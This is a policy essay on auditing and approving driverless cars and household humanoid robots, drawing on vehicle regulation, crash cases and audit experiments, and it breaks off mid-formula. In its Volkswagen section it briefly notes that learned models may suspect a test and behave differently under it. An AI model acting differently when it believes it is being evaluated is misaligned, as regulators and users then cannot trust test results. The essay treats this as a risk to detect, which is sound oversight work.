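American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes federal standards, such as how quickly a car must stop and how much force a crash-test dummy's chest may take. The maker decides how to check that a model complies, then sells it without prior government approval. NHTSA later buys some cars and tests them.

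When a carmaker concludes that its cars have a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, it must tell NHTSA within five working days and repair the cars for free. NHTSA can also open its own investigation and order a recall. This power extends to defects that no standard covers, including software defects.

The EU, Britain and Japan use type approval, in which an authority, or a laboratory it appoints, tests a representative car against UN regulations before sale. Other countries that apply the same regulation accept the result. The authority also checks that the factory keeps building cars that match the approved one. If a defect appears later, authorities can demand a recall, stop sales or withdraw the approval.

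A recall by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows how the American system deals with a driving fault. Waymo recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway trips after some drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. No federal standard had required a test of either skill before the cars carried passengers. A type-approval authority could have asked beforehand for evidence that the cars could handle construction zones, but it might also have overlooked the issue.

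Self-certification also lets a company act on its own reading of the rules. NHTSA is investigating Tesla's deployment of its Cybercab robotaxi in Austin, and the Cybercabs were already on the road when the investigation began. In September 2026, Techdirt, a blog openly critical of Tesla's chief executive, reported that Tesla had not taken part in the process through which Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, had obtained a federal exemption for its vehicles.

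Comparing road deaths in Europe and America doesn't settle which system is better, because roads, speeds and the distances people drive also differ.

### From testing the car to auditing its maker

A braking test is useful for years because cars of the same model brake in much the same way. But hackers change their methods, so a car that resists every known attack when tested may be vulnerable a month later. UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity (R155), in force since January 2021, therefore requires an assessment of the manufacturer before its vehicles can be approved.

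An authority first audits the maker's procedures for finding threats, testing its vehicles, watching for new attacks and responding to them. The certificate lasts up to three years. The maker can then apply for approval of a particular model. To get it, the maker must assess the model's risks, protect against them and carry out "appropriate and sufficient" tests of those protections. The authority checks a sample. After sale, the maker must report at least once a year on the attacks it has seen and whether its protections still work.

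R155 comes closer to requiring red-teaming than the EU's machinery rules do, because it explicitly requires the maker to test its defences before approval. But it doesn't set a number of attacks or require outsiders to carry them out. Like the FDA's cybersecurity guidance, it also focuses on intruders, so a robot regulator would have to add testing for jailbreaks.

The regulation affected what companies sold. When it became compulsory for all new cars in the EU in July 2024, Porsche withdrew its petrol Macan there instead of redesigning the car's ageing electronics. This shows that makers took the rule seriously, but it isn't evidence that the rule has prevented an attack.

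A companion rule, R156, covers software updates. The authority audits how the maker develops, checks and records them. Before each release, the maker must work out whether the update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the maker needs an extension of the approval. Otherwise it can release the update and keep a record. Inspectors can check what a car is running by using an identification number for the approved software. If an update fails halfway, the car must return to the old version or enter a safe state.

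Much of this would work for robots. But retraining a VLA may change how a robot does every chore, whereas a car's radio software can be updated without affecting the brakes. Almost every new model would therefore need an extension, and the authority would need a quick way to recheck each one.

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two closely related texts on automated driving. One is a regulation for countries that use type approval. The other is a global technical regulation that countries with other systems, including the United States and China, can write into their own law.

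UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that entry into force was expected in roughly a month, but the legal timetable for the type-approval regulation is longer. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027. Under the process the European Commission (2025) describes for UN vehicle rules, the EU can then make the regulation a requirement for type approval or accept it as an alternative to EU rules. The EU has had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022.

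GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records a meeting at which Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict tests with pass marks.

The authority first looks at the company's safety management system, which is how the company assigns responsibility for safety and handles risks from development until the cars leave service. The system needs periodic independent audits, both internal and external, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft. Under draft guidance collected by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority should check, among other things, that the company's safety policy includes "evidence of commitment to safety". A company could meet that requirement with slogans, so an auditor would learn more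 by asking when an engineer last delayed a release and what happened next.

The company then submits its safety case, which must define the taxi's operational design domain, including the roads, speeds and weather, and argue that the taxi poses no unreasonable risk there. The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, which can reveal situations nobody had imagined. The company must also show that its simulator is credible. The authority can ask for demonstrations or further tests.

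Once the taxis are in service, the company must record safety data, investigate serious events, report them to the authority and use what it learns to update its list of hazards. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a paper on putting the UN approach into practice, recommends monitoring that gives an early warning when a car departs from the behaviour on which its approval was based, including after an update. It also points out that a trustworthy safety case needs acceptance criteria, and that setting them is a large task. One proposed method uses sessions in which expert assessors judge the driving of ordinary people, but it would need many more of these sessions to reflect Europe's different driving cultures.

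The UN texts require a car to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", but don't specify a crash rate for that driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most new American cars, objects that nobody can currently measure whether a car meets this standard. American law requires safety standards to be objective, so that a maker can tell whether it complies. The Alliance also criticises the rule that automated driving "shall not cause collisions", because sensors get blocked and cars need distance to stop.

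Its criticism of audits is more fundamental. It argues that regulating a company's process doesn't guarantee any minimum level of safety, because the outcome depends on who does the work and who judges it, and a third party doesn't remove that subjectivity. It also objects that the draft covers even the qualifications of people who run simulations but never defines how much testing is enough. It still supported adopting the draft internationally.

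The Alliance is right that an audit can't replace a minimum standard of performance. But a maker can prepare its car for a published list of tests. Using audits and tests together would make it harder to get a dangerous car past the authority, provided that its staff can follow the evidence.

The American government isn't obliged to adopt the UN text. Countries that signed the 1998 agreement behind it are expected to start a domestic process to consider adopting it, and to explain in writing if they decide not to, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations. China has moved faster, publishing a mandatory standard for automated driving on 30 July 2026 that will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

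### A voluntary standard and a British law

Companies can also build a safety case around UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the American organisation UL first published in 2020. The standard lists topics the case must address and mistakes to avoid, and requires an independent assessment, but sets no maximum crash rate.

Its most useful idea for robots is the safety performance indicator, a measurement that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. If the safety case for a taxi assumes that it almost always recognises roadworks, the company counts how often it fails to. For the hot pan, the maker could count how often the robot's hand opened anywhere except over a marked surface. If the count rose, the maker would re-examine the safety case before a child got burned.

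Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally responsible for how its self-driving cars behave. The government must authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself, using safety principles meant to make such vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Regulators can fine the company, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false information, and the offence is more serious if somebody dies or is badly hurt as a result. In 2025 the government was aiming to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

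### Where the United States stands

No federal standard tests how well a car drives itself. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants to write one that defines the skills automated cars need and the tests to measure them, so that a maker can know "with certainty" whether its car passes. He aims to finish before President Trump's term ends, Claims Journal reported. The agency has also proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless cars and has reviewed how 81 existing standards apply to vehicles with unusual designs.

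NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021, under a standing general order that covers automated cars and the more advanced driver-assistance systems. An amendment in June 2025 gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. It also ended the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was that a car needed towing. The order gives the agency information it would otherwise have to find in news reports. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of AI safety, observes that the order also pushes companies to keep good logs.

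Congress has considered two bills that would require safety cases. One, the SELF DRIVE Act, covers automated vehicles generally. Under the draft lawmakers discussed in January 2026, manufacturers would submit a safety case to NHTSA but certify it themselves, according to Smart Cities Dive. A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February, according to The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), but the full committee had not agreed on it by June.

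The BUILD America 250 Act includes rules for driverless trucks. A committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), whose title wrongly suggests a vote of the full House. The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring makers to show, through a safety case, that a truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. A person would still have to be on board when a truck carried placarded hazardous materials.

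Neither bill was law in November, and both will lapse if they haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. But Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the House transport committee, has said he won't start "from scratch" on the transport bill, according to Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*. The safety-case rule for trucks could therefore return.

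States have filled some of the gap. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. A company needs another state agency's permission to carry paying passengers. It must also have $5 million in insurance or equivalent cover and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters. The DMV gets much of its technical evidence from the company's own statements, but it can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk.

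The DMV's 2025 proposal to revise these rules included a safety case and at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for cars. Under the failure-free rule, 50,000 miles without a failure can rule out only failures that happen more often than about once in 17,000 miles. The mileage requirement would therefore catch common faults but provide little evidence about rare crashes.

### Uber had no safety plan

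On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Once it detected the danger, it delayed braking for a second by design, in case of a false alarm. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and the safety driver was watching a television programme on a phone.

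The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate cars, blamed the crash on the driver's inattention and found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. Uber's self-driving division had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. It recorded its safety drivers on video but rarely watched the recordings. An auditor could have discovered this lack of review in a morning by asking to see the last month's reviews, whereas a test of the unmodified Volvo's brakes would have revealed nothing wrong.

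The car was in Arizona partly because rules differed between states. In December 2016, California had cancelled the registrations of 16 Uber cars because the company refused to apply for test permits. Uber then trucked the cars to Arizona, which didn't require permits. The investigators also criticised Arizona's lack of oversight.

### Cruise left out the dragging

California's permits didn't prevent a serious injury in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision, and the car pulled over as programmed, dragging her about six metres while she was trapped underneath.

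Cruise staff met regulators the next day but didn't tell them about the dragging. They tried to play some of the regulators a video of the whole incident, but the internet connection was poor. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. Three weeks after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

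A regulator that relies on reports needs the original recordings as well as the company's account of them. The maker of a home robot could automatically send the regulator recordings of the seconds before and after an injury, with the owner's consent or under strict privacy rules. Because Cruise needed permits to operate its cars in California, the state could take them off the road within a day, without first proving a defect.

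### Volkswagen built cars that recognised the test

Pre-sale approval can fail even when the test is precise. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test from clues such as steering, speed and air pressure. The cars ran their full emissions controls during the test, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

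European and American authorities had both approved the cars. American emissions law requires a government certificate before sale, although American crash-safety law does not. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The EU has since added road tests for emissions. It also lets the European Commission test cars already on sale and fine makers up to €30,000 per car.

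A robot maker could write similar software. A learned model might also behave differently under test without anyone intending it, since the models in Alt's study often suspected a test. A regulator could run the equivalent of a road test by buying robots anonymously and trying them in furnished homes that the maker has never seen.

### How often driverless cars crash

The strongest published results come from Waymo. In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers compared the company's cars with human drivers in the same areas. The study covered 56.7 million miles that the cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

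The choice of comparison is unlikely to explain all of these large differences. But serious crashes are rare, so the 85% figure depends on a handful of cases and could change noticeably. The total distance is also far too short to show a low death rate by itself, because the failure-free rule requires 275 million miles. The data stop before Waymo opened its freeway trips to the public, so they don't cover the fault that led it to suspend those trips.

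NHTSA publishes the crashes that companies report under its standing order, but not how far each company's cars have driven. A fleet that drives ten times as far will probably have more crashes even if it is safer. The agency warns against using these counts to compare companies.

This evidence does not show which rule works. During the study, California required permits at each stage, Arizona mostly accepted companies' own statements, and Texas needed no state permit. Waymo drove in all three, and its good record may owe more to its own caution than to any state's rules, since Cruise held California permits too. Waymo may also have met California's requirements in all three states because that was simpler than running two systems. Texas lawmakers voted in 2025 to require state authorisation, so researchers might eventually compare crash rates before and after the change, but they would have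 to account for software improvements over the same period.

### What robots lack

An examiner can start assessing a driverless car with the road code, which covers red lights, speed limits and who goes first at a junction. The Alliance notes that even these rules vary between states and often require judgement. No equivalent exists for a humanoid in a kitchen. Regulators could write a short code, starting with limits that an inspector can check, such as how fast a robot may move within a metre of a person and how high it may carry a hot liquid. They couldn't write a rule for every chore, so assessing robots would have to rely more on a safety case than assessing cars does.

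Robots also have no licensing system. California can withdraw a fleet's permit because one company runs all the cars. Home robots will belong to thousands of owners, some of whom may depend on them to get dressed, so switching them all off could also cause harm. A permit could instead cover one ability in the maker's software. If robots began spilling hot pans, the regulator could suspend hot-pan carrying by remote update and still let the robots fold towels, much as Waymo stopped freeway trips but kept driving elsewhere. This would work only if the maker could reliably disable a single ability, and a VLA that has learned to carry pans has no separate program for that task which the maker could turn off.

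The owner's skill matters too. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the UN rules but warned that a car's technical ability to drive itself doesn't ensure that an ordinary person will know how to use it safely. Car owners at least have driving licences, whereas no licence is required to instruct a humanoid.

A human baseline is harder to supply for household robots than for cars. Police and insurers have counted crashes for decades, and governments estimate how far people drive. Hospitals count scalded children, but nobody counts how often parents carry boiling water past a toddler, so the burn rate per trip that a robot would have to beat is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by asking a few thousand families to keep records. But a robot that spilled half as often per trip as a parent could still burn more children if families used it to carry four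 times as many pans, so regulators will need an absolute limit on injuries as well as a comparison with people.

Cars can also respond to trouble fairly simply, by slowing down and stopping at the side of the road. The Cruise crash showed that even this can injure someone when the software misidentifies what happened. A humanoid that loses track of a child while holding a pan has no equally simple response. Its maker should have to identify a safe way to stop for each type of load, and testers should interrupt the robot at the most dangerous moment of each chore to check whether the stopping method works.

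Perlo and colleagues consider some laws on autonomous vehicles and advanced robots a step in the right direction but insufficient for embodied AI. The parts that depend least on driving are the easiest to reuse for other robots. An auditor can check whether a robot company reviews near misses, and an inspector can read a software identification number like R156's, without a road code or a human baseline. A law can also punish a maker for leaving the worst part out of an accident report, whether the machine is a vehicle or another kind of robot.

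## Who should do the auditing, and do audits reduce harm?

Outside auditors report more truthfully when the company they examine can't choose them or set their pay. In an experiment on Indian factories, more truthful audits also led the dirtiest plants to pollute less. Random safety inspections of American workplaces have probably prevented some injuries, though studies disagree about how many. Nobody has run a comparable study of robot makers.

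### The robot, the file and the company

An audit of the robot can include the software comparison that would expose a PIP-style fraud. If 5% of the robots had the wrong software, the auditor would need to check about 60 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The auditor can also repeat some of the maker's tests to catch exaggerated results. The audit misses dangers the chosen tests don't cover, and the next update may make its results out of date.

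An auditor reviewing the risk file looks for missing hazards and unsupported estimates. In the file for Mia's kitchen, the auditor should ask how the maker knows that the robot will rarely hand her the pan. The review takes days and doesn't require a robot. But a file can be complete and consistent and still be wrong about the robot, so the auditor also needs to check some of its claims against test records.

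An audit of the company covers how it makes decisions. The auditor might ask who can stop a release and what happened to the ten most recent complaints. The answers provide evidence about robots the company hasn't built yet, which is why the UN rules on automated driving rely on such audits. These audits have the same weakness as module H of the EU's machinery rules, which is that a company can follow its procedures perfectly even if the procedures are poor.

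Audits depend on records, and a robot may not keep useful ones. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether a robot's logs show who requested an action, what carried it out, which rule the system checked and whether a person intervened. For a VLA, the logs should also include the camera images and the exact model version. An auditor could then run the same images through the same model to see whether it repeats a mistake, even if nobody can explain the mistake.

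### Four ways to choose an auditor

| Who audits | Incentive | Skill | Access to models and logs | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | Managers may punish bad news | They know the robot best | Full, if managers allow it | Grows with the company |
| Private auditors the company chooses | A harsh report may cost them the client | They can specialise | Depends on the contract, unless a law guarantees it | Grows with demand, but slowly |
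| Private auditors a regulator assigns | The company can't replace them | They can specialise, but may not know this robot | Needs a legal right | Needs several qualified firms |
| Government inspectors | Their income doesn't depend on the company | Robot makers may outbid the government for experts | Needs a legal right | Depends on the budget |

A company's own auditors can spot a problem months before an outsider arrives, so a law should encourage internal auditing. But internal auditors alone can't reassure the public, because they may have to criticise people who control their careers.

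Government inspectors avoid that conflict but are scarce. OSHA and its state partners cover about 8 million workplaces and can visit less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). A robot regulator would have an easier job if it concentrated on makers, since there are far fewer of them than homes or warehouses with robots.

Good tools can make up for some lack of expertise. Florida gave its restaurant inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of 1,000 possible violations. *Inspection Technology, Detection, and Compliance* (Jin and Lee) found that inspectors then detected 11% more violations. A similar list for robots could include default passwords and missing test records, but it wouldn't help with a hazard that nobody had thought of.

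### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to get a yearly audit from a private firm. The rules included sensible safeguards: audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000.

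Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. They put about half the plants, chosen at random, under new rules:

- A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
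- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The repeat readings, known as backchecks, showed that about 59% of airborne particle readings at plants under the old rules were above the legal limit, while auditors had reported 7%. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

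About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants. Air pollution didn't fall by a statistically significant amount, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator usually saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so moderate polluters had less to fear from an honest report.

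Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked the readings, and a plant that chose its own auditor could still pick a lenient one. They tentatively estimate that the package cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

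The problem also arose in Massachusetts, where companies that contaminated land had to hire a licensed contractor to score the severity of the contamination. A score above a certain threshold brought closer government oversight. Marion and West (2024), in *Socioeconomic Disparities in Privatized Pollution Remediation*, estimate that contractors marked down 40% of the scores that they could plausibly move below the main threshold. Contractors rarely adjusted the part of the score that rested entirely on their judgement unless a site would otherwise have landed in a more serious category. Sites just below the threshold were also less likely to get a thorough clean-up.

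A robot's hazard table creates the same temptation, because lowering one guess about probability can turn a fail into a pass. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to accept the lower guess.

Sending more inspectors may not be enough either. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) reports a second Gujarat experiment, in which randomly chosen plants were assigned more government inspections. Those plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited, but their average emissions didn't fall significantly. Because the extra visits were random, they were less likely than ordinary inspections to reach the extreme polluters that the regulator punished.

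### Do inspections prevent injuries?

The Gujarat experiments measured pollution. The best evidence on injuries comes from American workplaces. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, studied firms in dangerous Californian industries from 1996 to 2006. They compared 409 firms that officials had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar firms that had not been inspected. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, relative to the comparison firms. The study found no effect on jobs, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival.

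The US Department of Labor, in a review with the same title, rated this causal evidence as moderate. The researchers didn't know which firms had been in the draw but weren't selected, so they had to build the comparison group themselves.

The same team then studied a federal programme in which OSHA had used a lottery to choose among workplaces with high injury rates, and this time the researchers knew which workplaces had not been chosen. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, covers 13,251 workplaces. Those that OSHA selected had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years. For workplaces that inspectors visited, the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% cutoff for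 statistical significance.

In the published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) report a larger effect, with each inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The longer period may explain some of the gap. OSHA also later inspected 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, and different ways of adjusting for this may have contributed. The smaller estimate is safer to use because the team had committed to that analysis in advance.

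Even the smaller estimate makes inspections look worthwhile. Each one cost OSHA about $3,400, or $4,250 per serious injury prevented. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) uses an estimate of $50,000 for the average economic cost of such an injury. This comparison leaves out what employers spent fixing the problems.

Other studies of the same programme are less encouraging. Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*, found no statistically significant effect in either a randomised trial of 2,520 worksites or a separate comparison of 7,045. They warn that inspections could have had an effect too small for their study to detect. Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces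 just above and just below the injury rate that triggered an inspection. They found that inspections reduced one broad measure of serious injuries, but only in the following year and mainly in manufacturing.

These studies suggest that an inspection prevents a small share of serious injuries and that the effect may fade quickly. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most. Keeping some visits random still makes sense, so that no company can be sure of avoiding one.

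### How much of this applies to robots?

The finding about auditors' incentives should apply well to robots. It appeared in two very different countries, and an auditor who depends on repeat business would have the same reason to be lenient.

Backchecks are harder to copy because robot audits also involve judgment. In Gujarat, a second engineer could sample the same chimney and compare the numbers. A second team can also recount how often a robot's hand opened in 5,000 tests, or how many interventions appear in a recording. But two honest experts might disagree about whether a safety case is convincing, so a regulator should link auditors' pay to accuracy only for facts someone else can check.

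Because there are few humanoid makers, each auditor may also write too few reports for random rechecks to catch fraud reliably. If an auditor falsifies three reports and the regulator rechecks one audit in five at random, there is a 51% chance that none of the false reports is rechecked. Rechecking half of the audits reduces that chance to about 13%. Assigning auditors at random also requires several qualified firms. Gujarat's experiment drew on 42 firms in its first year, whereas the EU has struggled to find enough notified bodies even for medical devices.

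The injury figures apply least well to robots. OSHA selected workplaces that already had high injury rates, while a new robot has no injury record. A missing machine guard is also easier to spot than dangerous behavior in a VLA. But fixing one fault at the manufacturer could protect everyone who owns that robot model. Johnson and colleagues found that one inspection reduced serious injuries at the same firm's other sites by 2.2%, which is some evidence that the effects spread within a company. They detected no effect at other firms, so a regulator shouldn't expect an audit of one robot manufacturer to make its competitors' robots safer.

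A regulator could get better evidence by randomly selecting warehouses that use robots for audits and counting injuries afterwards. There are too few humanoid makers for a useful experiment on the makers.

### What Illinois will require of AI developers

Illinois has gone further than any other American state in requiring audits of AI companies. Its July 2026 law will require large frontier developers, the companies behind the most powerful AI models, to hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this.

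The audit concerns the company more than the model. According to DLA Piper (2026), these developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether they comply with the law's provisions on that framework. The audit report also contains recommendations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor assesses the company's internal controls and must have technical expertise in AI safety. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI safety auditors don't yet have detailed standards of that kind, as accountants do, so the first few audits may largely determine what the phrase means.

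Wilson Sonsini says the developer must give auditors everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, but can impose security rules. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

The law is weaker on independence. The auditor can't have any other financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system, so a harsh auditor would still be paid this year but might lose next year's contract.

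The Illinois law, like California's, will probably cover few robot makers, and it doesn't require the auditor to check how a model behaves in a robot. A robot law could borrow the Illinois rules on access and expertise, and also give the auditor the right to run the model on recorded incidents. It should let the regulator choose the auditor.

### When to audit

A yearly company audit is a reasonable starting point for makers of home humanoids. Li and Singleton found benefits only in the year after an inspection, which is a reason to avoid long gaps, though their evidence comes from workplaces rather than manufacturers. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business. A regulator could therefore assign the same team for three years and pay it a fixed fee from a pool funded by all makers. Government staff could recheck half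 of the audits and buy robots at random times to test them. Makers of small floor-cleaning robots could have an outside audit much less often.

A serious injury should trigger an extra audit, and so should a run of near misses that exceeds what the risk file predicted. After a serious injury, the auditor should get the original recordings within days and check whether other robots with the same software have nearly caused the same accident.

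Model updates need a quicker check, because a full audit of every monthly update would overwhelm the auditors. The auditor can confirm that the maker repeated its tests, and order a full audit if the update adds a new ability or affects a safety function. Qin and colleagues propose measuring whether a robot keeps relying on assumptions that no longer hold after an upgrade. For example, an update might make a robot walk faster while its person detector still triggers a stop at the old distance, which is now too short.

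Moving a robot to a new setting can invalidate assumptions even if its software stays the same. A rule that the robot may put down a hot pan only on marked surfaces might work in a family kitchen but fail in a care home where staff rearrange the tables every day. Qin and colleagues include this problem in their benchmark too, and cite a proposal by Bharadhwaj to audit robot learning during deployment. Such audits would be especially useful for robots that learn from their owners, since a factory audit can't cover what they learn later. Auditors can't visit every home, but they could examine logs from a random sample of owners who consent.

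Auditors should also consider complaints from employees. The Illinois law requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting process and to give monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern. A robot law could also let employees contact the assigned auditor directly, so that they don't have to rely on the executives they are criticising to pass on a warning.

If reported injuries trigger extra audits, makers have a reason to hide injuries, so the penalty for hiding one has to cost them more than the audit would. Extra audits also can't replace the yearly visit, because a company like the breast implant maker PIP can go for years without giving auditors an obvious reason to investigate.

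## Would liability, insurance or voluntary standards do the job at lower cost?

Liability, insurance and voluntary standards would probably not be enough by themselves. They avoid much of the cost and delay of checks before sale, and each gives robot makers some reason to be careful. But courts, insurers and customers need records of how a maker tested its robot and what the robot did before an injury. A maker has little reason to keep records that could help someone sue it, unless the law requires it. Outside checks are harder to justify than compulsory records, especially when the check is slow or the maker sells only a few robots.

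### What the checks cost

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the new machinery rules puts the cost of outside assessment at €25,000 or more for each new type of machine. Ending self-assessment for every machine then on the high-risk list would have cost companies a one-off €202 million, an average of €2,467 each. The average understates the cost to affected companies because it covers all 82,239 companies in the sector, including those that make nothing on the list.

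Companies' own estimates were much higher. They reported spending an average of 33 days and €275,000 on a type examination, and 1,393 days and €105,000 on a self-assessment. If those are days of staff time at €300 each, self-assessment cost more, at about €523,000 compared with €285,000. The companies may have counted ordinary design work in one figure but not the other.

The price of a medical-device review depends heavily on its depth. In the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA charged about $24,000 to review a 510(k) application and $541,000 for premarket approval, with large discounts for small companies, and these fees didn't cover the maker's own tests.

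These costs burden small firms most. A €275,000 examination adds €5,500 to the price of each robot if the maker sells 50 of them, but only €27.50 if it sells 10,000. But the European Commission found that small firms often prefer outside assessment because they lack laboratories and a well-known brand.

None of these figures covers a vision-language-action (VLA) model. The Commission said the cost of assessing AI safety systems was difficult to estimate, but expected it to be far lower than the cost of developing them.

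### The case for leaving it to industry

A mandate can also make immature methods a lasting legal requirement. The Commission proposed the machinery rules in April 2021, when it believed no machine on the market used AI for a safety function, and they do not apply until January 2027. If a 2024 law had listed specific attacks, makers might still be testing their robots against jailbreaks written for GPT-3.5. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring a result and leaving the methods to guidance, but then a small company has to guess what will satisfy the regulator.

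In *Safeguarding America's Humanoid Future*, Agility Robotics, which makes the warehouse humanoid Digit, asks the US federal government to prioritise voluntary standards "rather than prescriptive regulation". Its *Industrial Humanoid Policy* warns of "arbitrary regulations that stifle creativity" but accepts an "immense responsibility" to people the technology could affect.

Agility would save money under this policy, and Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) points out that the company is not a neutral party. Agility also wants tariffs, government purchases and tax incentives for robot buyers, so it does not oppose all government intervention.

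When the Commission consulted on the machinery rules, some groups with less to gain also preferred to deal with new technology through standards. They included the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, workers and other groups, and trade unions, which have no obvious interest in saving manufacturers the cost of certification.

In a classic 1984 paper, the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability can produce the same care as regulation for less money, because a company usually knows more about its own risks than a regulator does and courts have to act only when somebody gets hurt. He also explained that liability fails when a company can't pay for the harm it causes or is likely to escape a lawsuit.

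Clear rules can speed up sales. A French maker of autonomous farm robots told the Commission that it could supply only a few prototypes because no dedicated requirements or standards showed how to make its robot compliant.

### When does a check pay for itself?

A check before sale is worth doing when

p × H > C + D

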